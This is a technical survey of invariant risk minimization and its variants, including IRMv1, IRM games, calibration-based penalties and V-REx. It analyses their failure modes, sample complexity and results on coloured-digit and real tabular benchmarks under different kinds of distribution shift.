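The second attempt avoids computing the best classifier. Under squared loss, a linear w is optimal exactly when

E[Φ(X)·(w·Φ(X) − Y)] = 0.

These are the normal equations of least squares, and the squared length of the vector on the left can serve as the penalty. In the example, the vector's components are 0 and −10c, so the penalty is 100c², which is smooth and is zero only at c = 0.

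One loophole remains. Multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the penalty by 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w and training only Φ, which can absorb any rescaling. They also prove that, for linear predictors, a single number is enough for w. Φ(X) is then the prediction f(X) itself, and the "classifier" multiplies it by 1. The result is IRMv1, which minimises

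Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ·(dRᵉ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative measures whether scaling all predictions up or down slightly would reduce the risk in environment e. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and setting λ = 0 gives ERM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, still describes IRMv1 as the form practitioners typically use.

### One equation instead of many

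For squared loss, the derivative in IRMv1 is 2E[f(X)(f(X) − Y)]. A zero penalty therefore means only that, in each environment,

E[f(X)(Y − f(X))] = 0.

For a predictor f that is optimal given its own output, the invariance condition requires E[Y − f(X) | f(X) = z] = 0 for every value z. The single equation requires only that a weighted sum of these expectations be zero, so predictions that are too high at one value of z can offset predictions that are too low at another.

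Kamath and colleagues found a version of the two-bit example where this happens. X1 is now wrong only 10% of the time, while X2 is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. They consider predictors of the form w1·X1 + w2·X2. Let a = 0.8 be the average of X1·Y, and let b be the average of X2·Y, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in the two training environments. The penalty is zero if

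w1² + w2² + 2·w1·w2·a·b = w1·a + w2·b

in both. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2·w1·w2·a = w2. Either w2 = 0, which gives the predictors 0 and 0.8·X1, or w1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625, which gives w2 = ±0.33. The last two solutions use the unstable bit, yet their penalty is zero in every environment of this kind.

The table compares the outputs for w2 = 0.33 with the true average labels:

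| Input | Output | Average label, X2 wrong 20% | 25% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The output is too high in the first row and too low in the second. When each error is weighted by its row's frequency and output, the two cancel exactly, even in the test environment, where both are very large.

Because this predictor has a lower training risk than 0.8·X1, the linear form of IRM selects it. Kamath and colleagues report these losses, which are half the mean squared error:

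| Method | X2 wrong 20% | 25% | 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM with unrestricted classifiers | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

A stronger penalty makes the failure worse here, because the weight on X2 rises steadily as λ increases and the solution moves from ERM to linear IRM. Adding training environments does not help either, unless X2 is wrong at least 29% of the time on average. The extra solutions exist only if X1 is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time, so linear IRM finds the right predictor in the original example, where X1 is wrong 25% of the time. The same failure appears with cross-entropy when X1 is wrong 5% of the time.

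All three predictors in the table have the same sign as X1, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. Accuracy alone would therefore not reveal the failure.

Trained networks follow the theory only loosely. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the same error rates, using 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. In the original coloured-digit task, IRMv1 clearly outperformed ERM. But for both sets of error rates, the IRMv1 model chosen by its training objective had a test loss no better than always predicting 0.

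The penalty strength λ is also hard to set. Small sampling differences can leave the constant 0 as the only predictor that satisfies the linear condition exactly. In calculations by Kamath and colleagues, IRMv1 gave similar results on exact and slightly perturbed environments when λ was small, but it abruptly switched to predicting 0 on the perturbed ones once λ was large enough. λ should therefore grow with the amount of data, but they knew of no principled rule for choosing it.

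Even with a perfect penalty, IRM can select a predictor whose loss varies across environments. In the three-valued example, either input is a valid Z, so IRM chooses between them by training risk. The predictor based on the first input has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The predictor based on the second has a loss that varies between about 0.455 and 0.5, so IRM selects it if its loss is below 0.47 in all training environments. Requiring the whole distribution of Y given Z to be invariant would not prevent this, because both inputs meet that requirement too. An invariant joint distribution of Y and Z would rule out the second input, but some problems cannot meet that requirement.

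### Two ways around the linear classifier

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original condition but allows non-linear classifiers. The method gives each training environment its own classifier and predicts with their average. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the average classifier's risk in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, changing one environment's classifier alone cannot lower the risk in that environment. The average must therefore be optimal in every environment, because otherwise adjusting one environment's classifier could make the average optimal there. This argument works for any class of classifiers closed under addition and scaling, such as ReLU networks of arbitrary depth, but it does not prove that the updates reach an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than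 IRMv1's, with much less variation between runs.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, change the condition instead. They rewrite the zero-penalty equation as E[f(X)·Y] = E[f(X)²] and point out that the right-hand side varies between environments, so the equation doesn't keep either side constant across them. Their alternative requires E[f(X)|Y] to be the same in every environment, and its practical form requires only that E[f(X)·Y] be the same. In the case above, this means 0.8·w1 + 0.6·w2 = 0.8·w1 + 0.5·w2, so w2 must be 0.

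On coloured digits where the shape indicated the wrong label 10% of the time, their method had a test cross-entropy of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.73 for ERM. Its accuracy was 90%, against 91% for IRMv1, so its advantage was again in the confidence of its predictions. Both methods used an augmented Lagrangian, which enforces constraints without an extremely large penalty. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 had a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as giving each class a probability of 50%.

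Huh and Baidya's method applies to a narrower range of problems because it assumes that the distributions of the label and of the stable features are the same in all environments. In the chain X1 → Y → X2, the average of X1·Y is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, so their constraint would rule out the stable predictor.

### Calibration in every environment

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, apply the invariance condition to the model's own output. With labels 0 and 1, a classifier f is calibrated in every environment if

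Eᵉ[Y | f(X) = p] = p

for every environment e and every output p that occurs there. Suppose a model gives some patients a 90% probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The same output then means different things in the two hospitals, which suggests that the model relies on an unstable feature.

If a classifier f is calibrated in every environment, Z = f(X) satisfies the invariance condition. Conversely, if f(X) satisfies the condition, replacing each output with the average label for that output gives a calibrated classifier whose squared error is no higher in any environment. Calibration must hold at each output separately, which a zero IRMv1 penalty does not require. The misleading solution above is therefore not calibrated, because the average labels for its output of 0.96 are 0.95 and 0.93.

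Wald and colleagues prove two results for linear models with normally distributed features. In the first, all features are effects of a label whose frequencies are the same in every environment, and the mean and covariance of d unstable features vary between environments. Any linear classifier that is calibrated in more than 2d training environments in general position gives these unstable features no weight. In the second, the inputs include both causes and unstable effects of a numerical label, whose distribution may change. With enough environments, a calibrated linear predictor recovers the causal weights and ignores the effects. Both results assume unlimited data, no hidden variables and no direct influence of the environment on the label. Wald and colleagues regard the results more as motivation than as justification for using the method on neural networks.

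Calibration doesn't make a classifier informative, since always predicting the average label is calibrated if that average is fixed. Their training method, CLOvE, therefore adds a calibration penalty to the ordinary loss. For each environment it averages

(cᵢ − pᵢ)·(cⱼ − pⱼ)·k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

over all pairs of examples i and j. Here p is the model's confidence in its answer, c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and k is larger for pairs with similar confidence. If a model is overconfident at one level and underconfident at another, the errors do not simply cancel, as they can in IRMv1.

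Wald and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections that adjust a finished model's outputs with an increasing function. One fits this function to the pooled data, and the other minimises the largest squared error over the training environments. For models first trained with ERM, accuracy on three datasets with real shifts was as follows:

| Task | No correction | Pooled correction | Worst-case correction | CLOvE |
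|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Toxic comments, across demographic groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

Not all of this improvement can come from invariance. The last two tasks have two classes, so an increasing function only moves the cut-off between them and cannot remove a feature. The pooled correction does not compare environments, yet it accounts for most of the gain on toxic comments and half of the gain on tumours. The satellite results are better evidence for calibrating each environment separately.

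Calibration may also help to choose between trained models. Among 300 models trained on coloured digits, average calibration error in the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. However, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes the usual measure of calibration error as inherently limited when the data are a finite sample. This limitation matters more when each environment supplies only part of the data.

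Multicalibration, a related idea from fairness research, requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups at once. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), calibration alone does not guarantee a low loss, but multicalibration over a rich class of subgroups does. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibration can carry over to a new environment under covariate shift if the functions that define the subgroups can approximate the importance weights. The target population then resembles a reweighting of groups on which the predictor is already calibrated. This result does not cover changes in E[Y|X], where comparing environments is most useful.

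### Equalising risks

Another family of methods compares the size of the risk across environments instead of checking whether the classifier is optimal in each one. V-REx (Krueger et al., 2021) adds the variance of the risks across the training environments to the ordinary loss. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe it as more stable in practice than IRM's gradient penalty.

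Yoshida and Slavakis explain that the method is based on extrapolation. A predictor's risk is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of its training risks is its risk under the same weighted sum of the training distributions, and some weights may be negative. In the original two-bit example, following X2 is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. Weights of −1 and 2 give 30%, which is its error rate in an environment where X2 is wrong that often. Following X1 is still wrong 25% of the time. Minimising the extrapolated risk therefore favours X1, while minimising the larger of the two training risks favours X2.

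Equal risk across environments is a different requirement from the invariance condition. In the chain X1 → Y → X2, the stable predictor X1 has a mean squared error of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, because the noise in Y changes. The unstable predictor X2 has an error of 1 in both. A strong V-REx penalty would select X2 because it is the only linear predictor with equal errors, but its error rises when the noise in X2 increases. Among linear predictors, only X1 and the constant 0 satisfy the IRMv1 equation in both environments.

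When X1 is wrong 10% of the time, the methods' results are reversed. V-REx selects 0.8·X1, the best predictor with equal risks, which linear IRM misses. V-REx is therefore suitable if the noise in the label given the stable features is the same in every environment. IRMv1 tolerates changes in that noise but may accept predictors whose errors cancel.

### Repairs and analyses since 2025

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) identify a further weakness of IRMv1 in large networks. They prove that if the training risks sum to at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the derivative changes. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, rescaling its predictions can barely reduce the risk, so the penalty is close to zero whichever features the network uses.

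The repair squares the derivative for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, so it can be extrapolated in the same way as the risks. v-IRMv1 adds the variance of the new penalty across environments, while mm-IRMv1 gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty. However, the new penalty no longer tests invariance directly. In the original two-bit example, it equals 0.75 for the correct predictor 0.5·X1 and zero for the constant predictor 0. Only comparing the penalty between environments separates stable from unstable features.

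In a synthetic regression with two training environments, mm-IRMv1 reduced the squared error of the estimated causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. When the environments were more alike, it reduced the error only from 1.42 to 1.01. On images, v-IRMv1 did better than mm-IRMv1, probably because taking a maximum makes large networks harder to train. v-IRMv1 raised accuracy on coloured digits from 64.7% to 68.1%, and average accuracy over four datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%. On PACS, the gain was 0.4 points, much less than the variation between runs.

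Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse what happens to a spurious feature as a penalty becomes stronger. In their simplest model, the prediction depends on the feature through the product of two weights, w·θ, as in a two-layer network. A penalty proportional to w² can remove the feature completely at a finite strength. A penalty proportional to w²·θ² becomes negligible as both weights approach zero, so it shrinks the feature's influence but never eliminates it.

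Their formula for the remaining influence is

(|a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ),

or zero if the numerator is negative. Here a is the feature's correlation with the label, γ its sensitivity to the environment, μ the ordinary penalty on large weights, and m the curvature of the loss. The strengths of the two kinds of penalty are λ₂ and λ₄. With a = 0.7, μ = 0.1 and m = γ = 1, the influence is 0.6 without either penalty. Setting λ₂ to 4.8 reduces it to zero, while setting λ₄ to 4.8 reduces it only to 0.10.

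Penalties that match the average features across environments are of the first kind, and V-REx behaves mainly like the second. IRMv1 also behaves like the second when the feature's influence is small, but additional terms can make the influence fall, rise again or drop suddenly as λ increases. Wang and colleagues observed these patterns in small linear models and ReLU networks, and extended the tests to images of digits.

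The formula also applies to stable features, so a strong penalty can remove them if sampling noise makes them look sensitive to the environment. A suitable penalty strength exists only if the spurious feature disappears before the stable one as the penalty increases. In the linear experiments, the penalty weakened stable features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

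## For which kinds of shift does training for invariance beat ordinary training?

ERM and IRM have the same target predictor, E[Y|X], under covariate shift, but different ones when features are confounded or anti-causal. To compare the methods when data is limited, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) derived the number of examples each one needs, then trained both on four datasets of coloured digits, each with a different kind of shift. The experiments are small by current standards, but they allow a direct comparison between these kinds of shift.

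### How many examples does each method need?

The analysis uses a form of IRM that minimises the average training risk among predictors whose average IRMv1 penalty is at most a small allowance ε. Suppose there are K candidate predictors, the loss is at most L, and the derivative inside the penalty is at most L′ in size. The learner accepts a failure chance of δ and wants a training risk within ν of the lowest possible. For ERM, a textbook result guarantees this with

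(8L²/ν²) · log(2K/δ)

examples. For IRM under covariate shift, the guarantee needs the larger of

(8L²/ν²) · log(4K/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(4/δ).

(In the paper's summary the last logarithm is log(2/δ), but the proof gives log(4/δ).)

With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the logarithm in the leading term is 17.5 for ordinary training and 18.2 for IRM, so IRM's term is about 4% larger. If L = 1 and ν = 0.1, that means about 14,600 examples instead of 14,000. The difference arises because IRM can fail through a bad estimate of either the risks or the penalty, and the 5% is split equally between the two.

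IRM's other term does not depend on K, because under covariate shift the correct predictor m has a penalty of exactly zero and the learner only has to avoid rejecting that one candidate by accident. With L′ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the term is about 7,000, which is below the leading one. With ε = 0.05 it is about 28,000, so the 4% figure holds only if the allowance is not too strict.

Both results assume that m is among the candidates and that every input can occur in every environment. For infinite families of predictors, a term roughly proportional to the number of parameters replaces log K. Each formula gives a number of examples that is sufficient but may not be necessary. The similarity of the two guarantees therefore makes it plausible that the methods need similar amounts of data, but doesn't prove it.

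With confounded or anti-causal features, IRM's guarantee requires

(16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2K/δ)

examples, or about 28,000 with the same numbers and ε = 0.1. The squared distance between the learned weights and the correct ones is then at most ε. Here K matters, because any of the wrong candidates might slip under the allowance, so the estimated penalty has to be accurate for all of them. The fourth power comes from the way Ahuja and colleagues estimate the penalty, which is the square of an average. They pair up examples from the same environment and multiply the two derivatives, since the expected product of two independent copies is the square of their mean. Each product can be as large as L′², and n examples provide only n/2 pairs.

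This guarantee requires much stronger assumptions than the one for covariate shift. It assumes the linear model from Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem and a stricter version of general position. The candidates must also exclude weights close to zero, because the predictor 0 always has a penalty of zero. If the label is a polynomial of degree p in the stable features, the required number of environments grows like the number of inputs to the power p. The proof covers squared loss, and Ahuja and colleagues could not extend it to cross-entropy.

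Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the original proof of this result. Ahuja and colleagues published an erratum with a corrected proof and reported that their main findings did not change.

### Why more data does not cure ERM

ERM needs no more examples with confounded or anti-causal features than under covariate shift, but it converges to the wrong predictor. To see why, write u for the noise in the label and start from the correct weights, where the prediction error is exactly u. Under squared loss, changing the weights slightly leaves the pooled risk unchanged only if

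Σₑ πₑ · Eᵉ[u·X] = 0,

where πₑ is the share of the data from environment e. In the chain X1 → Y → X2, the average of u·X1 is zero, but the average of u·X2 is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. With equal shares the sum is 15, so ERM can lower its risk by giving X2 some weight. More examples only make the estimate of 15 more precise.

The sum can be zero by chance. If X2 had a positive correlation with the noise in one environment and an equally strong negative one in another, the two terms would cancel when the environments had equal shares, and ERM would ignore X2. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, as long as u correlates with the inputs in at least one environment, the terms cancel only for exceptional choices of the shares. Their result does not give the size of the bias, which matters in one of their experiments.

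### The original coloured digits

For the image task behind the two-bit example, Arjovsky and colleagues took the handwritten digits of MNIST and gave each image a preliminary label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flipped 25% of these labels at random and coloured each image red or green to match the final label, with the same error rates as X2 (10% and 20% in training, 90% in the test). They trained small networks ten times with each method and report these average accuracies:

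| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

A classifier that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. No rule can do better than 85% on new images from the training environments, so the ERM network, which scored higher in training, must have memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy is above 10%, which suggests that it also used shape to some extent.

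IRM came within about six points of the network trained without colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also checked the invariance condition directly by plotting the share of images with label 1 at each level of the network's output. The curves for the three environments were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but IRM's curves still separated at extreme outputs. Few images produce such outputs, so small differences there are hard to estimate and remove.

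### Four ways to colour a digit

In this dataset, colour is an effect of the label. Ahuja and colleagues kept it as their anti-causal version and built three others, in which colour becomes misleading for different reasons. The last column shows how often colour matches the label in the two training environments and the test environment. The figures for the confounded and hybrid versions follow from how those versions are constructed, assuming both labels are equally common.

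| Version | Label | Colour | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Given by the digit, never flipped | Random, but the selection favours some combinations | 90%, 80%, 10% |
| Confounded | 25% flipped | Shows whether the label was flipped, with errors | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Anti-causal | 25% flipped | Copies the final label, with errors | 90%, 80%, 10% |
| Hybrid | 25% flipped | Anti-causal for 80% of images, confounded for the rest | 82%, 74%, 18% |

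In the covariate-shift version, each image first gets a random colour. In the first training environment, the researchers then keep an image with probability 0.9 if its colour matches its label and 0.1 if not. These probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in the second training environment, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test environment. In the other versions, the colour error rates in these three environments are 10%, 20% and 90% respectively.

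In the confounded version, colour helps predict the label only when combined with shape. Ahuja and colleagues describe colour as correlated with the label, and they calculate that 70%, 65% and 30% of the images with label 1 have one particular colour in the three environments. But with balanced labels, the same shares apply to label 0, so colour alone is uninformative. Among 1,000 images from the first training environment, 250 have a flipped label, and 225 of those have the colour that signals a flip, as do 75 of the other 750. An image with this colour therefore has a flipped label in 75% of cases, so the best guess is the opposite of the label its digit would normally have. Applying this rule to that colour and following the digit for the other gives an error rate of 10% and 20% in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment.

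Test error rates, averaged over ten runs, were as follows:

| Version | Method | 1,000 examples | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | 47% | 16% | 8% |
| Covariate shift | IRM | 43% | 15% | 10% |
| Confounded | ERM | 65% | 67% | 68% |
| Confounded | IRM | 66% | 59% | 45% |
| Anti-causal | ERM | 78% | 75% | 72% |
| Anti-causal | IRM | 77% | 60% | 33% |
| Hybrid | ERM | 65% | 62% | 60% |
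| Hybrid | IRM | 67% | 51% | 33% |

A classifier that identified shapes perfectly would have an error rate of 0% in the covariate-shift version and 25% in the other three. The pattern of results matches the predictions. Under covariate shift, neither IRM nor ERM is consistently better. In the other three versions, IRM improves with more data while ERM barely does, but with 1,000 examples IRM has no advantage in any of them.

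In the confounded version, IRM's error of 45% is much lower than ERM's 68%, but only slightly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that confounding is harder to remove and may need more data. The network may also have moved towards uninformative predictions, which satisfy the invariance condition trivially.

The experiments do not directly test the sample-size guarantee, because they use two training environments, non-linear networks and cross-entropy, none of which the guarantee covers. ERM and IRM also trained for different lengths of time. ERM ran for 100 passes through the data, while IRM ran for 1,000 steps, or roughly ten passes at the largest sample size.

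A parallel set of regression experiments comes closer to the assumptions, with linear models, squared loss and ten inputs. The measure is the squared distance between the learned weights and the correct ones, after training on 2,000 examples:

| Version | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Confounded | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Anti-causal | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Hybrid | 0.74 | 0.58 |

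In the confounded version, IRM's error was far lower than ERM's with 50 examples (0.59 against 1.48), but the advantage had disappeared by 500. Ahuja and colleagues explain that ERM's bias is very small in this set-up, so IRM has little to remove. In the anti-causal version, IRM was better at every sample size, but its error stopped falling at about 0.53 once it had 1,000 examples. It didn't approach the correct weights, but the guarantee that it will do so requires about 20 environments for ten inputs, and this experiment had only two.

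### Why both methods can do badly under covariate shift

In their later work on the information bottleneck, Ahuja and colleagues list the covariate-shift digits among the datasets on which both ERM and IRM fail, although ERM is supposed to be safe under covariate shift. In the original comparison, both methods failed only with little data, and their errors fell to 8% and 10% with 60,000 examples. The later work used a harder version with ten classes, one for each digit, and a colour for each class. In one training environment, every image had its class's colour. In the other, 90% did and the rest had random colours, as did all test images. ERM reached an accuracy of 60% and IRM 61%, while a network trained on images with colours unrelated to their class reached 99%.

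The guarantee for ERM applies to the average risk in the training environments, and a small error there can become a large one elsewhere. If random colours include the class's own, only 4.5% of the training images have a mismatched colour, compared with 90% of the test images. An error confined to mismatched images is therefore 20 times as common in the test, and ERM's test error of 40% would correspond to an error of 2% on new images from the training environments. By that standard ERM had nearly reached the optimum, as the theory predicts. In the two-class version, 15% of the training images are mismatched, so the factor is 6, and a test error of 8% corresponds to an error of about 1.4% on new images from the training environments.

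More data would eventually close the gap, but it may take a lot of it. The formula for ERM guarantees the correct predictor, m, only if ν is smaller than the difference in risk between m and the next-best candidate. If a candidate that relies partly on colour has a training risk 0.01 higher than m's, the guarantee requires 1.4 million examples (with L = 1 and a million candidates).

Ahuja and colleagues attribute such failures to spurious features that take new values at test time. That explanation doesn't quite fit here, because the second training environment should contain every combination of digit and colour, though with only about 20 images of each mismatched pair. IRM can't make up for so few examples, because its penalty nearly vanishes once a network fits its training labels. Adding an information-bottleneck penalty raised the accuracy of both methods to about 72%, still 27 points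 below the network trained without misleading colours.

### How much the tuning decides

In the same later work, Ahuja and colleagues repeated the original, anti-causal task and found that IRM's success depended on how they chose the penalty strength. When they chose it using images from the test environment, as they say Arjovsky and colleagues had done, IRM was 67% accurate. When they used held-out images from the training environments, which is the only option if the test environment is truly unseen, IRM was 16% accurate, no better than ERM at 17%.

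This seems to contradict the 2020 comparison, in which IRM reached the same 67% with a penalty chosen on training environments alone. The range of candidate penalties probably explains the difference. In 2020 Ahuja and colleagues considered four penalty strengths, all between 10,000 and 100,000. The later grid had 25 values from 0.1 to 18,000, and at 0.1 IRM is almost the same as ERM. Relying on colour gives the highest accuracy in the training environments, so choosing the penalty by validation there favours the weakest one available. Leaving out weak penalties in advance amounts to assuming that a strong spurious feature is present.

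Coloured-digit datasets are useful because their designers know which feature is stable and how accurate a predictor based on it can be. If a method fails on them, the cause isn't the lack of a useful invariant representation in the data. A success is weaker evidence because there is only one spurious feature, it has two values, and its relationship with the label reverses completely in the test. In the two-class versions, both training environments also contain every combination of colour and label. These datasets can't show how often each kind of shift occurs in practice, and whether IRM is worth using depends on that.

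Ahuja and colleagues suggest training a separate ERM model in each environment and comparing the results. If the environments overlap and the models disagree a lot, the models probably rely on spurious features. The comparison has to include the models' confidence, because in the two-bit example the models from the two training environments both follow X2 and differ only in confidence. Disagreement can also be harmless, arising even when E[Y|X] is the same in both environments. In the ten-class digits, for example, if a model is trained only where every image has its class's colour, nothing in the training data favours shape over colour, so the model may disagree with one from the other environment.

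## Does enforcing the condition help on real data and in language models?

On real data, training for invariance has rarely beaten well-tuned ERM. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues give two reasons. The training environments usually don't reveal which features are invariant. Even when they do, a predictor restricted to those features may not predict well enough in the target environment.

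An example from their paper shows both problems. The label is Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and X3 and X4 are each equal to Y plus noise. X1, X2 and all the noises are independent and have variance 1. In a new environment, the averages of X1, X2 and the noise in X3 all rise by t, which gives these mean squared errors:

| Inputs used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
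| X1, X2 and X4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X1 and X2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1 alone | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

The best invariant set, X1, X2 and X4, beats the full set of inputs only when t exceeds about 1.2. It is also hard to find. If two training environments differ only in the average of X1, every subset that contains X1 passes the invariance test. Invariant causal prediction then returns X1 alone, the worst choice in the table, while IRM and V-REx keep all four inputs.

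Kostin and colleagues therefore use a few labelled examples from the new environment to choose between candidate subsets. They train a linear model on each subset using the old data, discard models that disagree too much with one trained on the new labels, and combine the rest. The number of new labels needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in risk between good and bad candidates. They prove that, with two candidates, no method can succeed with far fewer. In the example, the full set and the best invariant set differ in risk by 0.83 at t = 3 but only by 0.08 at t = 1.5, so the smaller shift requires about ten times as many labels.

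Real data may contain no subset of predictors that passes the invariance test. Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, using four training environments, three of them created by experimental interventions. Invariant causal prediction rejected all 512 subsets, and they attribute this to the many unobserved variables in such a system. In a second experiment, which used sensor readings from a light tunnel in three training environments, some subsets passed, so they could start from those.

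### Do causal features transfer better?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran the broadest test of causal features, with 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used existing research to sort each task's inputs by causal role. In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, they counted four of the 25 inputs as clear causes: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" inputs added obesity, diet and others that may both affect diabetes and be affected by it. Six inputs, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were probably effects of diabetes.

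They tried 50 settings for each training method and selected models by validation accuracy in the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models with all inputs were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, in both training and new environments. Their accuracy also fell no more from training to new environments, within the margin of error. Adding known effects of the label to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new environments. IRM and V-REx need at least two training environments, so they could be tested on only eight tasks. They typically did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal or arguably causal inputs.

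The size of the difference depended on the task. For diabetes, accuracy in the new environment varied by only about one percentage point between the sets of inputs.

This is strong evidence against selecting inputs by their causal role in data of this kind, but only indirect evidence about the invariance condition. Nastl and Hardt didn't select inputs for which E[Y|Z] stays fixed. A cause can fail the condition when other causes are missing, and their causal sets left out many inputs, keeping only five of 7,491 in two intensive-care tasks. The new environments in these datasets may also be far from the worst case. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They conclude that the theory is sound but its assumptions rarely hold in such data, and that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which these methods succeed.

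In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute these results to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. In the earlier farm example, the confounder is the weather. Adding an input that closely tracks the weather would make E[Y|inputs] more stable, even if that input had no effect on the yield. Similarly, adding a variable for English proficiency helped the income model that Liu and colleagues moved from California to Puerto Rico.

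They measure violations of the condition by I(Y; E|Z), the information that the environment E still provides about the label once Z is known. It is zero exactly when the distribution of Y given Z is the same in every environment. A basic identity shows how it affects prediction:

I(Z; Y) = I(Z; Y|E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E|Z).

The left side is the information Z provides about the label in the pooled data. The first term on the right is the average information it provides within each environment. For the unstable bit X2 in the two training environments of the two-bit example, the identity gives 0.40 + 0 − 0.01 = 0.39 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for the stable bit X1. If the data also include an equal share from the environment where X2 is wrong 90% of the time, the total for X2 falls to 0.45 + 0 − 0.42 = 0.03 bits. An input that violates the condition can therefore be the better predictor as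 long as new environments resemble the training ones. This may usually be the case in Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

For a 2026 conference, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, compared several methods using the same three sets of inputs. Accuracy in new environments was as follows:

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
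| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For every method except IRM, nearly all the improvement came from adding inputs that may well be causes. The remaining inputs changed accuracy by half a point or less. The narrow causal sets probably did badly mainly because they left out relevant causes, so the result is weaker evidence against causal methods than it first appears.

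However, it is no more favourable to IRM. With all inputs, IRM was 71.2% accurate in the training environments, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary neural network. IRM lost accuracy everywhere and had no advantage in new environments. An overly strong penalty could cause this.

### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

Doubts about invariance methods on real data go back to 2021, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many methods, including IRM and V-REx, on image datasets. According to Nastl and Hardt's summary, they found none that systematically outperformed ERM. Gardner and colleagues reported similar results for tabular data in 2023.

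These comparisons may favour ERM because they select models by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, which rewards unstable features that are accurate there, as the coloured digits showed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports better results on real datasets when models are selected by a measure of conditional independence instead. Its own training method was about as accurate as its competitors on average but had the highest accuracy in the worst environment, which a benchmark reporting only averages would not show.

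Benchmarks also differ in the kind of shift they contain. Kaur and colleagues describe two kinds, which other researchers distinguished in 2022. In a *diversity shift*, an irrelevant attribute takes new values, such as new angles of rotation. In a *correlation shift*, the attribute's relation to the label changes, which is the problem the invariance condition addresses. On rotated digits, IRM and ERM were about equally accurate, at 61.2% and 61.9%. On coloured digits, IRM reached 50.0% and ERM 30.9%. But guessing would also give 50%, so this version of IRM had probably stopped using colour without learning to use shape.

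Many real datasets combine several shifts, so a poor result on them doesn't show which shift caused the failure. Satellite images, for example, may differ in both region and year. When Kaur and colleagues changed colour and rotation together, IRM's accuracy fell to 39.6% and ERM's to 25.2%.

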